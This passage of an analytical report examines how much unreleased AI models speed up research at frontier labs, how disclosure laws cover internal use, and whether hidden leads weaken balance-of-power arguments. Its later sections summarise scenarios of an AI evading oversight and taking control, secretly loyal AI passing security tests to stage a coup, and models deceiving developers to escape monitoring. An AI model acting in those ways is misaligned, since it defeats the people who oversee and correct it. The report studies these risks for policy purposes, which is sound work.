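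METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. If AI supplied four-fifths of the additional speed, the speed-up due to AI alone is

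1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimate a speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

Readers can't check METR's explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because a list of what speeds up AI research would be very useful to a competitor. The attribution to AI still depends on the judgment of a small team, whose members did not all agree on the overall estimate.

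### Whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two

In its August risk report, three months before METR's report, Anthropic was slightly more cautious, writing that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

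The two positions are closer than they appeared in the headlines. METR's figure of about 2 covers every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic was estimating only the effect of AI. The part that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7, is also below 2.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold if capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

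That reading is reasonable but open to dispute. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, which is easier to show than that AI alone doubled the pace.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

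Cotra argues more broadly that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. AI capability grows because companies train with more computing power and find better algorithms, and AI assistance speeds up only the search for algorithms. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress, algorithms must now contribute three to raise the total from two to four. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

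Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that human work and experimental computing matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of human work. Researchers must then work four times as fast to double algorithmic progress and nine times as fast to triple it. The required speedup also grows over time because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Cotra estimates that it is now around 10 times, after several months of faster progress, with wide uncertainty.

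In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the staff answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI tools made them three times as fast, but they put the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

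### What eight times as much code implies

Code output gives another estimate of researchers' speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked how much of the gain survives if coding is only part of the job. In a standard economic model, where researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by the square root of the increase in code:

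8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Researchers' overall gain is fairly similar whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding and need only about a fourfold gain per hour to produce eight times as much code. If it is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding and more on everything else, so they need a much larger gain per hour to produce the same amount.

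Longer code is a bigger problem for the estimate. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the estimate to about 2.1. Engineers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, because writing code now takes little effort. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed with the modeling and the conclusion.

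Kwa's figure is for the speed of researchers, and research as a whole speeds up less. One estimate Kwa uses suggests that research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, so researchers who are 2.8 times as fast would make research only about 1.8 times as fast. To double research speed, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as fast. That is below Cotra's 4 to 9, mainly because Cotra also counts growth in training computing, which AI assistance does not speed up. For the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's report implies, Kwa's conversion gives researchers who are 2.6 times as fast, and Cotra's gives nearly 6 times if algorithms and computing previously contributed equally to progress. Both results are compatible with the same observed progress, so neither code counts nor staff polls can replace a direct measurement of how fast the models improve.

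### Computing power and work that resists automation

Limited computing power reduces the extra lead even when a private model is much better than a public one. Suppose the leader's private model makes its researchers four times as fast, while a public model makes its competitors' researchers three times as fast. By Kwa's conversion, the leader's research becomes 2.14 times as fast and its competitors' 1.83 times as fast. The leader's researchers are a third faster than its competitors', but its research is only 17 percent faster. A three-month lag then adds about 0.9 months to its lead.

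Forethought, a research organization, examined two computing constraints that could stop AI progress from accelerating indefinitely. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new model may take months no matter how skilled the researchers are. Forethought concluded that both constraints would slow progress but that companies might work around them, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

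*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes others.

Some research tasks are also hard to automate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes newer data that OpenAI published in November on its agents. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

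Such unevenness limits the total gain because the slow tasks soon take up most of the time. If AI makes three-quarters of a researcher's work ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the whole job goes

1 / (0.25 + 0.75/10) ≈ 3.1 times as fast

Making that three-quarters a hundred times as fast would raise the overall speedup only to 3.9 times. A new private model therefore adds much more by doing work that public models fail at than by doing their usual work faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

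Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do inside these companies. Forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores to estimate the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80 percent of the time. Their estimates are 33 times the length of the longest tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at that rate, and 41 times the length for Google's agents. The ratio has been growing.

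This is a strong objection to forecasts that convert an index score directly into months of unsupervised work, but a weaker one to METR's finding, since a company can improve its models faster even with agents that handle only short tasks. But METR measured that improvement on well-specified tasks, where benchmarks are likely to mislead most about real work. If Anthropic's models have improved twice as fast at gradable problems but much less at choosing what to research, the next speed-up will be smaller than the index suggests.

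### Competitors' private models

The formula's least realistic assumption is that competitors have only public models. OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. A competitor's private model might give it a speed-up of 1.8, when the best public model would give it 1.5. The leader's extra lead from a three-month release lag would then fall from 1.5 months to 0.6. If the competitor's private model is better than the leader's, the leader loses ground during its own release lag.

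Private use therefore probably gives OpenAI and Anthropic less of an advantage over each other than over companies that depend on their products. Liberty writes that Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, and that a company in this position may fall further behind if its own models can't match its rivals' unreleased ones. Open-weight developers have a similar problem.

Research speed depends on more than the quality of the model. In an earlier estimate, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x later. It attributed the rise to stronger models, better tools and people learning how to use AI. A competitor that builds good tools around a public model may therefore narrow the lead of a company that has a better model but uses it badly.

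### A rough size for the extra lead in late 2026

No one has published a measurement of the most important difference, which is how much slower Anthropic would be if its staff had to use the version its customers can buy. METR estimated only the total speed-up at a company that uses its own newest models.

A rough estimate is still possible. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up due to AI was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. It would then have risen by about 0.08 a month. If the whole rise came from better models, and competitors' best model is older than the leader's by the length of the release lag, the extra lead per cycle is about

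0.08 × lag²

The added progress grows with the square of the lag because a longer lag gives the leader more time with its private model and also makes the public model more outdated. At this rate, a six-week lag adds about six days of progress, a three-month lag adds three weeks, and a six-month lag adds three months.

The three-month case comes to 0.75 months, half the figure in the opening example, because the implied difference between private and public speed-ups is 0.25, not 0.5. The figure could be lower, since some of the rise since May must have come from better tools and more staff. The private models on METR's chart also scored only 1.6 or 1.7 index points above public models of the same date, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Such a small advantage in general ability is unlikely to change research speed much, unless the private models are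 much better at AI research than at everything else, as Model 2 may have been.

The rate of 0.08 a month could also rise. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If each month of model progress added 0.3 to the speed-up, a three-month lag would be worth 2.7 months of progress. Some proposed rules would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor, which would remove most of this gain during the wait. A rule that only delayed public release would increase the gain.

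## What outsiders can find out, and what the law requires

To work out a true lead, an outsider needs to know when each developer first used a model internally and how capable it was then. The extra lead from private use also depends on how much the model sped up research. Developers have this information, and outsiders have mostly relied on what they choose to publish. No law required Kaplan's charts of Anthropic's unreleased models, for example. According to 机器之心, the charts show that Anthropic's November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. OpenAI had included an unreleased November model in a similar chart on November 22.

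Several laws now require companies to report on models that only their own staff use, but mainly on the dangers.

| Rule | Covers a model used only internally? | What the developer must do | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ training operations | Describe how it manages internal risks; summarize risk assessments; report serious incidents | The public gets the description; a state office gets the rest in confidence | Summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days |
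| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on nearly the same terms | The same, and register with the state | The public and a new state office | From January 1, 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably | Undergo an independent audit | Auditors, at least | Yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | Describe safety procedures; report serious incidents; report in detail on models it markets | The EU's AI Office | Detailed report when the model goes on the market |
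| White House accord | No specific duty reported so far | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Auditors | By December 31, 2026 |

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires a company to publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, other than mainly for testing or development. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use. A restricted release does seem to count as deployment, so a model like Mythos Preview would need a report when partners received it, six weeks after staff did.

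Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have separate duties covering internal use. They must publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft and how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't request them under the state's public records law.

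These summaries may contain little about how far ahead a company is. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or escaping control. A six-month lead over competitors is not such a risk by itself, so a company could submit a complete and honest summary without mentioning a benchmark score or the date staff began using the model.

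Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office and say whether they involved internal use. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Starting in 2027, the office will report yearly on incidents without naming the companies.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. Unlike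 California's SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper, who analyzed the version signed in December 2025. But it gives a new office the power to make rules, which could settle some questions that both laws leave open.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check a company's account of its unreleased models against its records. Neither of the other two states requires such a check. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish.

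### Europe's disputed coverage of internal use

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company running its own system inside the EU probably falls under the act. The act covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, so the case for the underlying model is less direct. But according to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, a company's model should count as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually connect a model to company code and tools before using it, so most internal models would qualify.

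A developer could argue that everything its staff do with an unreleased model is part of developing the product, and is therefore covered by Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper reply that using the system for the company's own work already puts it into service, which ends the exemption.

Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a company could argue that automating AI research fits this description. Kwon and Casper think the exemption is meant for cases such as a model that scientists deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. They think research aimed at a commercial product shouldn't qualify. The word "sole" would also make it hard to exempt a general model that is used for routine programming as well as research.

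Pistillo considers the question still open. Location complicates it because a company could argue that using a model in California does not put it into service in Europe. Pistillo examines two possible responses to this argument, one based on provisions that cover organizations using AI in the EU and the other on provisions that cover systems whose output is used there.

The EU's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, but it binds only companies that sign it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. When a company markets a model, it must send the AI Office a report on how the model has been used, including any role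 in developing other models.

European regulators could learn a lot from that report about a model's history before release, but they would receive it only once the model goes on the market. Until then, they mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and notice of serious incidents. A company might never have to submit a detailed report on a model it does not plan to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

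### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

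These commitments apply to the company as a whole, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for a product launch. But hiring an auditor doesn't tell the public which models a company has, and the standards for what the auditor will check don't exist yet. A company also faces no fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper find that the laws share weaknesses because they are modeled on product safety rules, in which a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it. Internal use doesn't follow such clear steps. California and New York require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company depends on the results. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited group before giving it to staff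 more widely, so the definition could move the date of the review by weeks.

A model can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. Europe's code lists specific changes that call for a new assessment, such as more computing power per answer, but the company still decides when its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

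Regulators also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A US Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they could use that power only if they knew the company had trained a model large enough to fall under the bill. New York's registry solves only part of this problem, because it identifies the companies but not their models.

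Regulators already know that Anthropic and OpenAI have strong private models, so the greater difficulty is verifying what the companies say about them. State officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. By comparison, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site at nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

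### Can a computing threshold identify frontier models?

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), both SB 53 and Anthropic's figure count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. If Anthropic counts operations the same way the law does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under the law.

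The law still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But its duties on internal use apply to a developer's frontier models, so a smaller model could take over much of a company's research without appearing in any quarterly summary. The law only encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models.

California's threshold may still cover some Claude models, despite Kaplan's statement. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. These models also gave Anthropic its clearest private lead. Kaplan referred only to released models, so the unreleased ones could be larger. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, so it may cover Claude models that California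 does not.

Any fixed computation threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train at the end of 2026 could be matched a year later with about 7 × 10²⁵, and California's rules would not apply to the newer model. backslashN worries that proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters would have the same problem, because dangerous models might soon need only small clusters.

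California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It can recommend that the legislature change them, but can't change them itself. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on computing power makes it fairly easy for developers to tell in advance. A threshold based on capability would fit the danger better, but nobody knows a model's exact abilities before training it.

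Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based on pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so by this measure Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be no stronger than GLM-5.2, which has the same base model.

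Delaney and colleagues propose comparing each internal model with the developer's public ones instead of setting a fixed threshold. The developer would have to report a model if it was more capable than the public ones, had weaker safeguards, or came from a new training method that made its behavior harder to predict. This would cover Model 2 whatever its size. The weakness is that the developer would make the comparison itself.

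### What developers could report

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. A company would answer them every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. They include how the models score on tests related to AI research, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of the company's AI use runs on internal models. Because answering everything would be a burden, the paper recommends starting with four:

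- which worrying behaviors the company monitors for and how it would respond,
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models,
- what safeguards apply to internal models, and
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

The question about abilities would help outsiders estimate the capability gap. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave that question a lower priority. Length of use is the most important missing number for judging a lead, but the lower priority makes sense for judging danger, where it is more useful to know what a model may do and who supervises it.

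Delaney and colleagues' guide for companies is stricter about timing. A company would argue that a model was safe to use internally, and would have to send a full update within 14 days if a new model seriously undermined that argument. It would still have to report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. The guide separates the danger of a model acting on its own from that of an employee misusing it. For each, the company would explain whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

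Some of the evidence the guide suggests would help measure the research speed-up. A company could report what fraction of its real programming tasks a model can complete, how quickly the computation needed for a given result is falling, and how teams with and without AI perform on the same research. It could also compare what it spends on running AI for research with what it pays its researchers. None of these measures the speed-up directly, but a regulator who received them every quarter could tell whether the speed-up was rising.

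Anthropic voluntarily publishes some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In June 2026, the company also proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That is half as often as California's default schedule.

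### Assessing companies instead of releases

Many companies' safety policies concentrate on testing a model before its release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, better than powerful AI. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harms that can happen earlier. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training ends, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself could sabotage research while staff are using it.

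METR still considers such tests necessary because they can catch dangers from customers. But it also wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what future models will be able to do, and disclose their policies for unreleased models.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into an assessment of the industry. Its spring 2026 study of four companies was the first such exercise. METR now recommends examining incidents inside a company, whether the company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

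This schedule covers hidden models better than tests tied to a release do. An assessor who visits in March can examine a model that will go on sale in June, or one that will never be sold. Assessors could still miss a model that the company starts and stops using privately between visits, though the company's records should show it. Participation is also voluntary, which is a larger limitation.

### Making a model wait before it builds the next one

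Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to limit how quickly AI can improve AI. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay. It is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

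The earlier formula for the extra lead shows how much such a wait would remove. Suppose that during the wait, a company's researchers can use only models as good as those on sale. The formula then becomes

extra lead = (release lag − wait) × difference between the private and public speed-ups

and the extra lead is zero if the wait is longer than the lag. With a difference of 0.5, the results in days of unassisted progress are:

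| Wait | Release lag of 105 days | Release lag of 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 23 |
| 14 days | 46 | 16 |
| 60 days | 23 | 0 |
| 90 days | 8 | 0 |

Anthropic's own 14-day wait would therefore remove only about an eighth of the gain in a case like Mythos Preview, while the proposed legal minimum would remove more than half. The benefit would shrink if the company responded by holding the model back longer. The rule would also not restrict other private uses, such as the product work Sottiaux's team did with Astra.

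Which models a rule covers depends largely on how it defines "much stronger". A rule based on general ability might not have covered Model 2, whose advantage was mainly in internal work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but not enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to slow down alone for that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

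Amodei's principles also include evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations. They could check when a waiting period began, which outsiders could not verify from a company's announcements.

### Secrets, rivals and other costs

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, or reveal a large training run long before the resulting model appears. If disclosure showed that a company had moved many more chips to internal research, its competitors might feel pressure to do the same, which would speed up the race that disclosure was supposed to make safer. Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions in METR's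 November study.

Some details could also help attackers. A description of how a company watches its employees would help an employee who wants to steal a model, so Delaney and colleagues would put it in a confidential annex. METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft.

Companies can reduce these drawbacks by publishing summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details only to regulators. SB 53 already lets them remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the original for five years. Confidential reporting requires a government to have secure facilities and staff who understand the material. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already manage this. Charnock and colleagues expect most of a company's expense to come from setting up the reports, since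 later ones can reuse tests it already runs. They also warn that a company might look less hard for problems if it has to disclose what it finds.

### What each rule would reveal about a lead

Release dates are public, so the main facts outsiders lack are when a developer first used a model internally, how capable it was then, and how much it sped up research.

| Rule or proposal | Date of first internal use | Capability before release | Research speed-up | Who would know |
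|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Not required | Only as it affects catastrophic risk | Not required | State officials |
| SB 315 | If auditors examine it | If auditors examine it | If auditors examine it | Auditors |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, in the report at release | Mostly at release | Evidence on AI research ability | AI Office |
| White House accord | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | Auditors |
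| Charnock and colleagues | Roughly, from 90-day reports | Yes | Partly | Regulators; the public in summary |
| Delaney and colleagues | Usually within 14 days | Yes | Several indicators | Regulators; the public in summary |
| METR's assessments | If the company shares it | Yes | Yes, as an estimate | METR; the public after redactions |
| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, if the wait starts then | Whether it is "much stronger" | No | Whoever enforces the rule |

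Frequent reports would make the dates more precise. If two companies each report every three months, a regulator may know only that each model came into use sometime in the previous quarter. Its estimate of one company's lead over the other could then be wrong by up to three months in either direction, nearly as much as the four-month gap Epoch measured between closed and open models in early 2026. Reports within 14 days would reduce the possible error to two weeks.

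Even then, a lead over a foreign competitor would remain uncertain, because the formula requires both companies' lags and California is unlikely to learn when Z.ai's staff first used GLM-5.3.

The public would not see most of these dates, because the companies would report them in confidence. A developer could publish the date of first internal use once a model was on sale, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview when it announced the restricted release. The date would let outsiders calculate the exact release lag, and by then it would reveal little about how the company built the model.

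## What a hidden lead does to the balance-of-power argument

Some people expect advanced AI to stay manageable because many systems of similar strength will keep one another in check. If one company or its AI turned hostile, everyone else could resist with their own AI. Outsiders judge whether systems are similarly strong mainly by comparing released models, so they may not notice if a hidden lead undermines this argument.

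### The optimistic case

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the argument in the most detail. His essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, urged people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He later applied the idea to "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

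In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A measles patient infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so the number would fall to one or fewer, and outbreaks would tend to die out. Even imperfect defenses might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose, if they made an attack likely to partly fail.

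Buterin also expects computer security to favor defenders in the long run, because once anyone can use an excellent AI bug-finder, software companies will find the flaws in their code before they ship it. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that acts in their interest. It could be slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them and still point out the tricks.

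Others hold parts of this view. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious AI, though he relies more on responsible companies setting the standard than on equality between them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that broad participation is how society avoids catastrophic failure, and wants a public research commons with computing power on the scale of the leading companies. Tom Davidson of Forethought commented on Buterin's reply in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Davidson thought that if Buterin is right, a world where only one company makes its AI trustworthy is safer than it seems, which is a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into a single project.

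The argument has two main premises. The *parity* premise is that several developers have AI of similar capability. The *access* premise is that defenders, such as hospitals, software companies and local governments, can use AI about as good as an attacker's. If both are true, no single system should be able to overwhelm the rest. Buterin does not assume that they will stay true, and writes that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

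### Parity among developers, access for defenders

Similar public models don't prove that two labs are equally advanced. Anthropic and OpenAI began selling Fable 5.1 and Astra within two days of each other in September 2026, and both had stronger unreleased models by the end of the month. The public products might have been equal while one of the hidden models was far ahead of the other, and customers had no way to find out.

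Access can fail even when parity holds:

| Situation | Do developers have similar capability? | Can defenders use the best AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies sell their best models | Yes | Yes |
| One company is ahead and sells its best model | No | Yes, for as long as it keeps selling |
| Several companies have equally strong hidden models | Yes | No |
| One company has a much stronger hidden model | No | No |

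When several companies have equally strong hidden models, they may restrain one another, but a hospital under attack from any of them has only public models for its defense. Buterin's argument depends on defenders like that hospital. He lists three conditions for a successful defense: local authorities that the dominant AI does not control must run physical security, the dominant AI must be unable to disable everyone's computer defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

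Secrecy threatens the computer defenses most directly. Buterin grants that a superintelligent bug-finder available only to the attacker would find many flaws in the short term, and his long-term optimism assumes that the tool is "out in the open". Air filters depend less on who has the best model, because they trap particles whichever AI designed the virus. But people have to install the filters before an attack, and they rarely hurry to prepare for a capability they don't know about.

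Access to a model doesn't guarantee protection either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked in the LessWrong discussion why, before cases of AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of it. Defenders had the technology and did not use it in time. A release lag adds to that delay, since defenders can't begin adapting to a model until they can use it or at least learn what it does.

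### Fears of concentrated power

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research worry that secret AI research could let an AI escape control or a company gain power unobserved. They warn that a company whose AI rapidly improves itself could gain economic and political power that eventually rivals a state's, without democratic checks. Access also varies within a company, and if only a few executives can use the strongest model and nobody inside can overrule them, they might use it to stage a coup.

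*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, 2025), a Forethought report, describes how such a coup might come about. Senior officials in an AI project or a government could obtain exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and build up their power until they could seize control. Leaders could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test and carry out a coup only after an army had adopted them.

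A hidden lead matters most for exclusive access, and two of Davidson's remedies would protect the access premise. AI projects would share their frontier systems with several outside parties, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The second remedy is weaker if every supplier sells governments much less capable AI than it uses itself, but it still makes it harder for one company's secretly loyal AI to end up in every critical system.

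"AI 2027" describes an AI taking power without anyone planning a coup. In late 2027, an AI takes over all of a company's research and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, the successor is superintelligent, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, nobody acts effectively partly because only the company and a few senior officials see the acceleration, while public models are months behind. The AI has effective control long before it attacks in 2030.

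*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by Kokotajlo, says a company might choose such secrecy because its leaders would fear public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. They would probably tell the White House anyway, so that the president would treat any whistleblower as a traitor instead of being surprised by the news and perhaps shutting the project down. A few dozen people would then decide whether the AI was trustworthy. Kokotajlo used to think openness would worsen the race between companies, but has concluded that they will race about as hard as they can regardless.

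These are scenarios, and no published evidence shows an AI company preparing anything of the kind. The 2026 record also shows more openness than Kokotajlo feared. He guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they have unreleased models, but they have not given outsiders enough information to tell how far ahead those models are.

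### If rivals have hidden models too

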